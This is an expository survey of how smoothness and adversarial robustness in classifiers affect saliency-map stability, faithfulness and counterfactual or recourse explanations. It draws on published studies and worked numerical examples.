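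Researchers praise saliency maps for four qualities that don't always occur together. A stable map changes little when the input changes little. A sparse map puts most of its total score on a few pixels. A map can also resemble what people see, such as the outline of a dog. A faithful map gives high scores to the pixels that the network's prediction depends on. If the image itself were used as the map, it would be stable and look exactly like the object, but it would contain no information about the network. Helland and VanHoudnos call the gradients of robust networks "human-recognizable" instead of "interpretable" because they are not sure that a recognisable gradient explains a decision.

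### How gradient maps work

The gradient map for an input x is ∇S(x), where S(x) is the logit of the predicted class. Its entries show how fast the logit changes as each input value changes. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that this map relies on a first-order approximation of the network. It therefore describes S only close to x.

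Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline x₀, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x₀ to x and multiplies each entry by the change in that input value:

(x − x₀) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇S(x₀ + t(x − x₀)) dt,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x₀).

Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part. Late layers have few spatial positions, so the result is a coarse heatmap that looks smooth whatever the network's curvature in pixel space.

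A saliency map also depends on which output is differentiated. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The added function cancels when one logit is subtracted from another, so Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, also examined the gradient of the logit gap between the predicted class and its closest rival.

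### Why curvature makes maps unstable

If an input moves by a small shift δ, its gradient map changes by approximately the Hessian times the shift:

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ ∇²S(x)·δ.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses this formula to explain why two almost identical images can have very different maps. If the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 50, a shift of length 0.01 can change the gradient by 0.5. That change is large for a gradient of length 1 but negligible for one of length 100.

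The simplest curved model applies one nonlinear function g to a weighted sum, S(x) = g(w·x), so its gradient is g′(w·x)·w. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that when the input shifts by ε·sign(w), the relative change in each pixel's score grows with the number of inputs. This change is the same for every pixel, so the whole map becomes brighter or dimmer but keeps its pattern. Their experiments divide each map by its sum, which would cancel the change. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) prove a stability bound for the same kind of single-unit model, so their bound also covers only changes in the map's overall brightness.

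The pattern can change once the network has units with different weights. Take

S(x) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. Its slope is never more than 1. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is (1, 0), so the map gives all the credit to the first feature. At (1, 1.01) the gradient is (0, 1), and all the credit goes to the second. The two inputs are 0.014 apart and have the same score.

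The crease in ReLU causes this jump. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, rounds off the crease and approaches ReLU as β grows. The table shows the maps when softplus replaces ReLU.

| Input | ReLU | Softplus, β = 100 | Softplus, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (1, 1.01) | (0, 1) | (0.27, 0.73) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.73, 0.27) |

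Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, put the argument in terms of surfaces. All inputs near x with the same score form a level surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If the surface bends, the gradient turns as the input moves along it. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let d(p, q) be the length of the shortest path along the surface between two inputs p and q. For a softplus network whose gradient does not get too close to zero,

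‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q),

where λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value and C depends on the weights. On a circle of radius 0.1, for example, the curvature is 10, and moving 0.1 along the circle turns the gradient by one radian, or 57 degrees.

This is the curvature of a level surface through the image, not of the decision boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, but that does not prove it also flattens the level surfaces through the images.

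### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked gradient, integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT maps of 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. DeepLIFT traces differences from a baseline backwards through the network. Each attack altered the image in up to 300 small steps, and they kept only altered images that still had the original predicted label. One attack lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the third attack moved the map's focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck.

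When random noise raised or lowered each pixel by 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in that group on average, though the overall shape of the maps changed little. The deliberate attacks disrupted the maps far more, and integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

On CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changed the saliency map fastest was usually close to perpendicular to the direction that changed the score fastest. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also almost perpendicular, so this shows only that the two directions are largely unrelated. That is still a reason to test the stability of maps separately, because a network can have stable predictions and unstable maps.

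Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made one image produce the map of another. Starting from an image x and a target map h_t, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the saliency method, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives, so they ran the search on a softplus version and tested the result on the original network. With a VGG-16 network and 100 ImageNet images for each of six saliency methods, the altered images had maps that closely resembled their targets. No prediction changed, and the differences between the original and altered images were hardly visible.

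An unstable map can still be faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the map changes because this sensitivity changes quickly between them. In the example with two features, each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly describes the function at its own input.

### Smoothing the explanation or smoothing the model

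Dombrowski and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the explanation. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the map comes from a copy with softplus activations and a β of about 1. In their experiments, lowering β recovered the original map from the manipulated image. Maps smoothed this way also resisted attacks aimed at the smoothed method itself, although they were not immune.

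SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with a single ReLU unit, averaging over a suitable noise distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. In deeper networks, the two methods gave visually similar maps. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs both passes for each of its noisy copies, of which there are typically 10 to 50.

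Either method explains a different function from the one that made the prediction. In the last row of the earlier table, at (2, 1), the second feature doesn't affect the ReLU network's output unless it rises by 1 or more, but the smoothed map gives it 27% of the credit. The map could still be useful, since it shows which features matter somewhere in the neighbourhood, but it describes the network's response at that input less faithfully.

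A network that also uses softplus to make its predictions avoids this mismatch, because the map and the prediction come from the same function. The change need not reduce accuracy. When Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a small CIFAR-10 network and retrained it from its existing weights, test accuracy stayed at 73%.

A model can also be trained directly for stable saliency maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes adversarial training in which the attack targets the saliency map instead of the prediction. On MNIST, a stronger penalty made the maps much more robust with little effect on accuracy, and the maps of unaltered digits also looked better.

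### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

The gradient of an ordinary network usually looks like noise, while Tsipras and colleagues observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks show recognisable parts of the image. Etmann and colleagues tried to explain this through the distance to the decision boundary. They measured the alignment between an image and its map by

|x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖.

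For a two-class linear classifier with no bias, the distance from an image x to the decision boundary equals the length of the projection of x onto the gradient of the logit gap. A more robust classifier of this kind therefore has a gradient more closely aligned with the image.

With a bias, alignment no longer equals the distance to the boundary. The earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has an alignment of 2 at the input (2, 1), but the boundary is only 1 away. At (0, 0), the distance is also 1, but the alignment is 0. Alignment also changes if one shifts the pixel values, for instance by subtracting the mean image, even if the classifier is adjusted to make the same predictions.

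Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks they had made robust by penalizing the squared input gradient of the loss, not by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a range of penalty strengths. On ImageNet, networks with a higher median distance to the boundary also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

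The explanation works much less well for individual images. Distance and alignment were highly correlated across images in an MNIST network, but not visibly correlated in any of the ImageNet networks. On ImageNet, the product x·∇S(x) was also about as likely to be negative as positive, so the median alignment there measures how widely this product spreads around zero. Photographs vary most in their broad light and dark areas, so a gradient made up of such areas could increase the spread without matching the particular image. Etmann and colleagues attribute the weak link on ImageNet to the networks' nonlinearity, and suggest that the gradient penalty makes the networks behave more like the linear example.

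Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on where the data lie. They assume that images occupy a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to an image then has a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. A network is robust off the manifold if the part at right angles has little effect on its output.

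For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the output changes by about ∇f·u, where u is the noise. The mean square of this change is σ²‖∇f‖², and the off-manifold part contributes σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. The off-manifold share is therefore

‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖².

This is also the share of the squared gradient that points away from the data. So for small noise, off-manifold robustness is the same property as having a gradient that lies along the data.

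The earlier two-feature example shows the effect on a saliency map. The logit gap is θx₁ + cx₂, and both training points lie on the line x₂ = 0. With θ = 3.54 and c = 35.4, 99% of the squared gradient is along x₂, where the training points don't vary, and x₂ scores ten times as high as x₁ in the map. Adversarial training sets c to zero, which leaves only x₁, the feature that separates the classes.

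Srinivas and colleagues make a similar argument for real networks. A robustness penalty may penalize slope equally in all directions, but the network must respond to differences between the classes to keep the ordinary loss low, and these differences lie along the data. Training on the combined objective can therefore reduce the slope in other directions with little increase in the ordinary loss.

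A saliency map can lie along the data and still fail to highlight the right object. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same kinds of background, the background varies from image to image but is irrelevant to the label. Srinivas and colleagues call the background the distractor and the animal the signal, and prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier contain no distractor part. The proof does not cover the hypothesis that people find a gradient recognisable exactly when it lies on the signal. The division between signal and distractor also breaks down when backgrounds help to identify the class, as they can in datasets with many varied classes.

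In experiments, networks trained with gradient penalties, noise-based smoothing or PGD were all more robust off the manifold than on it. This property correlated well with perceptual alignment, measured by how closely the networks' gradients resembled those of a generative model. Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish weak, "bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently. More smoothing is not always better, since a network that gives the same output for every image has a blank gradient map.

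### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues measured several qualities of saliency maps in the same networks. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). For each dataset, they compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original feature map. Because the block is part of the network and affects its predictions, it smooths the model and not just the explanation.

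Sparsity is the Gini index of the map, which is zero if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a single pixel has the entire score. Output-side instability is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, over nearby inputs with the same prediction. Faithfulness is the average drop in performance as an algorithm removes the highest-scoring pixels and fills the gaps from their surroundings. The table gives the results for gradient maps, averaged over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

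| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
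| | Faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, though only slightly on ImageNette. It also made them more stable under random noise, as measured by the structural similarity between the maps of clean and noisy images. The smoothing block improved this stability further, most on ImageNette.

Bhusal and colleagues, however, conclude from the instability scores that adversarial training can make maps less stable relative to the output. Part of this result may come from the formula, which divides the change in the map by the change in the output. If the map changes by 20% in two networks, but the logits change by 0.1 in one and 0.05 in the other, the second network's instability score is twice as high, although its map is just as stable and its output is more stable. Adversarial training is designed to reduce changes in the output, so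 it tends to shrink the divisor. The formula also measures each pixel's change relative to its original score, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. Sparse maps have many scores near zero, where large relative changes are common.

Smoothing clearly reduced instability on Fashion-MNIST but barely changed it on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 2.55 to 2.54. With the Gaussian filter, instability on all three datasets was still higher than under standard training. Replacing the filter with a simple local average lowered instability on ImageNette to 2.52, below the standard network's 2.74, but did not help on CIFAR-10.

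Faithfulness changed little except on ImageNette, where the smoothing block raised it from 0.13 to 0.19. With integrated gradients on the same dataset, adversarial training raised it from 0.33 to 0.40, and adding the block gave 0.38. These scores are hard to compare between networks because the drop in performance when pixels are missing depends on the network as well as the map. A network that fails whenever any pixels are missing would score well even with a poor map.

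These maps also come from less accurate networks. On ImageNette, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.3% with standard training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the smoothing block.

In a user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for 20 images, ten each from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used a scale from 1 to 5 and did not know which network had produced each map.

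| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's, and 15% the standard network's. In their comments, they praised maps that matched the object. The study is good evidence that people prefer the smoothed network's maps, but it did not test whether the maps helped them understand the network, because participants did not have to predict what the network would do.

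### What mixup does to saliency maps

Mixup lowers the slope between training examples, but this alone does not change which pixels a saliency map highlights. For example, halving every logit halves the gradient but leaves the pixels' relative scores the same. Mixup can change the map's pattern only by changing the gradient's direction.

In the two-feature example, mixup leaves c unconstrained, so it does not favour the clean map over the one dominated by the second feature. The latter map is faithful, because a small change in x₂ would change the prediction. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the input (1, 0) the attributions (3.54, 0), because x₂ does not differ from the baseline. These attributions correctly account for the rise in the score from the baseline to the input, but they do not show that the network is most sensitive to x₂.

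Methods that cut and paste patches may more directly affect which parts of an image a network uses. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes better object localisation as an aim of CutMix and its variants. A network that has to recognise a dog from part of its body may learn to use more of the animal, which would spread a Grad-CAM map over a larger area but not necessarily make the map more faithful.

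Won, Bae and Kim (2023), in *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, found that several mixing methods made networks less interpretable, and that mixing the labels contributed significantly. A network trained on images with pasted patches may stay accurate when a test removes important pixels, which would make a faithful saliency map look wrong. The researchers' measure of interpretability reduces the influence of this resistance to missing pixels.

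### Shattered gradients and skip connections

Depth can also make gradients unstable, and skip connections reduce this effect. In an untrained ReLU network with random weights and very wide layers, the gradient passes backwards only through the active units in each layer. If a share q of the units active for one input are also active for another, each layer without a skip connection multiplies the cosine between the two inputs' gradients by about q.

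In a residual block, the gradient also travels along the skip path, which is the same for both inputs. If the branch adds r times the mean square that the skip path carries, each block multiplies the cosine by

(1 + rq)/(1 + r).

The table gives the cosine after several layers or blocks for q = ½. In the third column, the branch and the skip path contribute equally. In the fourth, every branch adds the same fixed amount, so the branch at block l has relative strength 1/l. The last column uses a weak branch with α = 0.1, for which r = α²/2.

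| Depth | Plain | Residual, r = 1 | Residual, r = 1/l | Residual, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 50 | About 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000006 | 0.16 | 0.88 |

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that the correlation between gradients falls exponentially with depth in plain networks, until the gradients resemble white noise, but falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections.

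The calculation concerns untrained networks and inputs with quite different active units. For two nearly identical images, q is close to 1 and the gradients stay similar for longer. Training also changes the weights, so the result does not show that a trained residual network has stable saliency maps. Experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that skip connections offer little protection against a deliberate attack. The researchers manipulated the gradient maps of ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have skip connections, about as well as those of VGG-16 and AlexNet, which do not.

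### Whether a cleaner map is more faithful

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients carry more information about the label than those with the smallest. This was true for adversarially trained networks but often not for standard ones. They also built a dataset in which each image combines a handwritten digit with a second block that is irrelevant to the label. The gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted mainly the digit.

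This is the best evidence that the cleaner maps of robust networks are also more informative. However, the first test measures whether the highlighted pixels are useful for the task, which is not quite the same as whether the network uses them. If a network relies on a pixel that is useless for the task, a faithful map should highlight it and would therefore score badly.

The result also concerns a change to the model, so it does not support smoothing only the explanation. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawback of doing that. ReLU networks can have sharp transitions that depend on individual pixels, and methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by explaining a simpler surrogate for the network. If a standard network does depend on scattered pixels, a clean map leaves out part of the reason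 for its prediction.

One way to test a saliency method is to change the network and see whether the map changes too. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* cites earlier work that requires maps to respond to changes in the model and in the training labels. If a method still produces a clear outline of a dog after the network's weights are randomised, it is detecting edges in the image rather than explaining the classifier.

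## What smoother models do to counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input, changed so that the classifier gives a different prediction. If a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, the counterfactual might be the same application with a higher income or a smaller loan. Researchers call the explanation recourse when it is meant as a set of changes for the applicant to make. Unlike a gradient map, which depends on the slope at the input, the nearest counterfactual depends on where the decision boundary lies.

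### Finding the nearest change

The earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has a logit gap of −1 at the input (0, 1), so it predicts the second class. The shortest path to the boundary is the shift (0.12, 0.16), which runs along w and has length 1/5 = 0.2. Any slightly longer step in this direction changes the prediction. A person who can change only the first feature has to increase it by about 0.33 to reach the boundary.

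Doubling the weights and the bias does not move this counterfactual. Steepness matters only if the new prediction also has to be confident. Giving the first class a probability of 0.875 takes a shift of 0.59 with the original classifier and 0.39 with the doubled one. A method that makes the function less steep without moving the boundary therefore increases the distance to a confident counterfactual but not to the nearest one.

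For a nonlinear classifier, |F|/‖∇F‖ only estimates the distance to the boundary. For example, the boundary of F(x) = x₂ − x₁² is a parabola. At (1, 0), F is −1 and its gradient is (−2, 1). One gradient step of the estimated length, 0.45, leads to (0.6, 0.2), where F is −0.16 and the prediction has not changed. The nearest boundary point is about 0.54 from the start, in a direction 14 degrees away from that of the step. Repeating the step, recalculating F and its gradient each time, reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.55 from the start.

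ReLU networks add another difficulty, because the gradient may be at right angles to the extension of a nearby piece of the boundary, not to the boundary itself (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021, *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*). For example, if the boundary is x₂ = |x₁|, a gradient step from (0.5, −2) ends at (−0.75, −0.75). That point would be on the boundary if the right half continued in a straight line, but the boundary turns upwards at the origin.

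### Why the nearest change to an image looks like noise

Finding the nearest counterfactual is mathematically the same problem as finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. In the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier, an ℓ2 change of 0.25 could alter nearly every prediction of a standard network, while the closest two images of different classes were 2.75 apart. The nearest counterfactual for such a network therefore changes the image far too little to turn one object into another.

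In the two-feature example with the logit gap 3.54x₁ + 35.4x₂, the nearest boundary point to the training point (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10). Almost all of the change is in x₂, and the new point is still far from the other class at (−1, 0). After adversarial training removes the dependence on x₂, the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), halfway to the real example of the other class.

*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) describes a standard network that gave a real image a 63% probability of being a car and 36% of being a ship. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 could raise either probability to 100%, but the only visible difference was high-frequency noise. Such a counterfactual accurately describes the network's behavior but does not help a person understand what distinguishes a ship from a car.

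### Counterfactual images from RATIO

Augustin, Meinke and Hein developed a training method called RATIO, which applies adversarial training to images from outside the dataset as well as to the usual training images. It minimises

E_in[ max over ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε_i of L(y, p(z)) ] + λ · E_out[ max over ‖z − x‖₂ ≤ ε_o of L(u, p(z)) ],

where p(z) is the vector of predicted probabilities and u gives every class the same probability. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second asks the network to stay maximally uncertain throughout a region around each outside image. For CIFAR-10, the outside images came from a collection of 80 million small pictures, with ε_o = 1.

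The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The number after each method is ε_i. For the last column, an attack of radius 1 raises the network's confidence in images from outside the dataset. The column gives the chance, in percent, that the network is more confident about a random CIFAR-10 image than about a random attacked image.

| Training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Separation from attacked outside images |
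|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 1.6 |
| Adversarial, 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 42.0 |
| Adversarial, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 57.4 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.3 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 83.6 |

Augustin and colleagues first rescaled each network's logits to make its confidence match its accuracy more closely, which leaves the decision boundaries unchanged. To make a counterfactual, they then searched within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the original image for the image with the highest probability of the target class. This gives the most confident counterfactual within that distance rather than the nearest one.

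RATIO counterfactuals often showed class features such as pointed ears on cats, wheels on cars and antlers on deer, even at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, however, ordinary adversarial training with a radius of 0.5 produced very similar features. Training on outside images had a clearer effect on confidence. For one outside image, a network adversarially trained on SVHN assigned a 99% probability to the digit 2 before any change. The RATIO network assigned that digit 10%, which rose to 84% only at a radius of 2.

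Augustin and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not measure how plausible the counterfactuals are. Appachi Senthilkumar (2024) tried to measure this in a bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, using the average distance from a counterfactual to its 100 nearest real examples of the target class. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced this distance both just past the boundary and deep inside the target class. On a table of Californian house prices, the strongest adversarial training reduced it from 1.67 to 1.20 just past the boundary but raised it from 2.36 to 2.76 farther in. The thesis tested only one small network design per dataset, but its results are weak evidence that suggests the benefit for images may not carry over to tabular data.

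### The cost of moving the boundary away

In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on three tabular datasets about credit risk, income and bail. As they raised the adversarial training radius from 0 to 0.3, the changes that recourse methods recommended became larger. Validity, the share of recommendations that produced the desired prediction, fell to zero on average at radii above 0.2.

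The increase in distance from an input to its counterfactual is expected for robust models, because the largest radius within which a prediction is robust equals the distance to the nearest counterfactual when both are measured in the same norm. Krishna and colleagues bound the difference in distance between robust and standard models, but they do not prove that the distance is larger for the robust model.

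The fall in validity is harder to interpret, because the searches had limited resources. One of the methods minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x′, x),

where s is a target score and d a distance. Take the squared ℓ2 distance, with s = 1 and λ = 5. Starting from (0, 1), this search crosses the boundary of the classifier with w = (3, 4) and ends at a gap of 0.67. If the weights and bias are ten times smaller, it stops only about halfway to the same boundary. A low validity score can therefore mean that the search gave up too early, not that there was no counterfactual to find.

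In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) argue that the problem is using one radius for everyone. If the boundary is at least ε from every example of both classes, nobody can get recourse with a change smaller than ε, and every counterfactual on the boundary is at least ε from the nearest real example of the desired class. They tested two alternatives on income and credit data. One gives each training example its own radius, which grows when the training attack fails and shrinks when it succeeds. The other, max-margin training, pushes the boundary away from correctly classified examples that are close to it.

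Both alternatives required smaller changes to the input for recourse than fixed-radius training did, and with max-margin training the changes were almost as small as with standard training. The counterfactuals were also closer to real examples of the desired class, though Hardy and colleagues report this comparison for only one recourse method. Networks trained with either alternative were more robust than standard networks, but less robust than fixed-radius networks to perturbations within the fixed radius.

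Hardy and colleagues found it unintuitive that max-margin training could add robustness without raising the cost of recourse. One possible reason is that they measured robustness on the whole test set but recourse only for people with a negative prediction. A boundary that moved away from approved applicants and stayed near rejected ones would produce this result. Such a boundary would also protect the lender more against attacks on approved cases than against manipulation by rejected applicants.

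Recourse that requires only a small change is not always good. Hardy and colleagues give the example of an applicant who follows a plan that wins approval without making repayment more likely, which puts both borrower and lender at financial risk. A larger change is worth making only if it reflects a real difference between the classes, and a robust model can require more change than that difference justifies.

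In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used an image-generating diffusion model to make small changes intended to alter the true class of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Standard networks usually recognised the new class, but robust networks did very poorly and often kept the old label. Robust networks were also less confident about training images with such a counterfactual nearby. For these images, a counterfactual explanation of a robust network's decision would have to change the image past the point where its true class changes. The main weakness is that Yeats and colleagues checked the new labels mostly with standard classifiers, and they acknowledge that some of the SVHN images failed.

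Another approach is to train for good counterfactuals directly. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), the algorithm generates counterfactuals during training, pairs each with a real example of its target class, and uses them alongside adversarial examples.

### Same accuracy, different counterfactuals

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the final classifier. They froze a pretrained network that turns each input into a vector, then trained several linear classifiers on the same vectors, changing only the random starting weights. For each example, they searched for a vector that received a different prediction, within a fixed distance and number of steps. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest results among the classifiers, in percentage points.

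| Data | Frozen network | Range in accuracy | Range in counterfactual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 0 | 33 |
| MNIST | Vision transformer | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 0 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | DINOv2 | 14 | 36 |
| Film posters and plots | Vision transformer and RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

When Gemou and colleagues varied the weight decay, they found nearby counterfactuals less often as the mean distance to the boundary grew, while accuracy hardly changed. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore differ greatly in how often a nearby counterfactual is found. Curvature cannot explain the difference, because the boundary between any two classes is flat in this space.

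Distance to the boundary predicted success much better than accuracy or loss. Adding the distance to nearby examples of the target class improved the prediction further. That distance also distinguishes changes that end among real examples from those that cross the boundary into an empty region.

Some of the variation may come from the search itself, which is designed to raise the rival class's score but not to lower the current class's score. Adding the same vector to both classes' weights changes the search direction without moving the boundary between them, and random starting weights can differ in this way. The experiment also changes vectors rather than inputs, so a successful change may not correspond to any realistic image or text.

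### Validity after retraining

A bank may retrain its model before a rejected applicant applies again. Black and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals stay valid after retraining with a different random seed or with one training example removed. In the worst case, the models disagreed about the counterfactuals 94% of the time.

A counterfactual exactly on the boundary has no protection against such changes. If retraining moves the bias of the linear classifier from −5 to −5.3, the point reached by the shift of 0.2 has a gap of −0.3, and the classifier rejects it again. A shift of 0.3 in the same direction would have left a gap of 0.2 after retraining. For a linear classifier, a larger shift in this direction reliably protects the counterfactual.

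A deep network can have another decision boundary beyond the first. Suppose an applicant is at 0 on a line and the network approves only values between 1 and 1.4. Moving to 1.2 puts the applicant 0.2 from either boundary, while moving farther, to 1.35, leaves only 0.05 to the nearer one. In the experiments of Black and colleagues, the distance between a counterfactual and the original input explained only about 5% of the variation in how often the counterfactual failed, with one exception.

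Black and colleagues found that a low local Lipschitz constant and a confident prediction were better signs of a lasting counterfactual. This fits the guaranteed radius from the discussion of robustness, which grows with the logit gap and shrinks as the slope increases. They also proved that when retraining changes only the last layer, a smaller local Lipschitz constant limits how much the average gradient around the counterfactual can change. This gradient contains information about nearby boundaries.

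Stable Neighbor Search looks for counterfactuals with high confidence and a low local Lipschitz constant. On several tabular datasets, it found more consistent counterfactuals that required small changes to the input relative to other methods. It picks smoother regions of an existing network, so its success does not show that training a smoother network would have the same effect. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that the required changes can grow steeply as validity under a changed model approaches 100%, and that both methods it compared were less reliable for neural networks.

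### Mixup and residual connections

No study appears to have directly tested whether mixup improves counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation* (2021) mixes hidden representations to create counterfactual examples for training rather than for explanation.

Mixup may move high-confidence counterfactuals closer to real examples, as the example with training points at −1 and +1 suggests. The boundary stays at zero, so the nearest counterfactual for −1 does not change. But a very steep classifier reaches a probability of 0.875 just past zero, while mixup moves the counterfactual with that probability to 0.55, more than halfway to the real example at +1.

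But mixup is unlikely to prevent noise-like counterfactuals. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, barely visible PGD perturbations changed a mixup network's prediction for at least 94% of the images.

None of these experiments isolates residual connections either. Gemou and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed by 65 percentage points in counterfactual success on MNIST, though their accuracies differed by only 1 point. But both models have residual connections, and they differ in many other ways.
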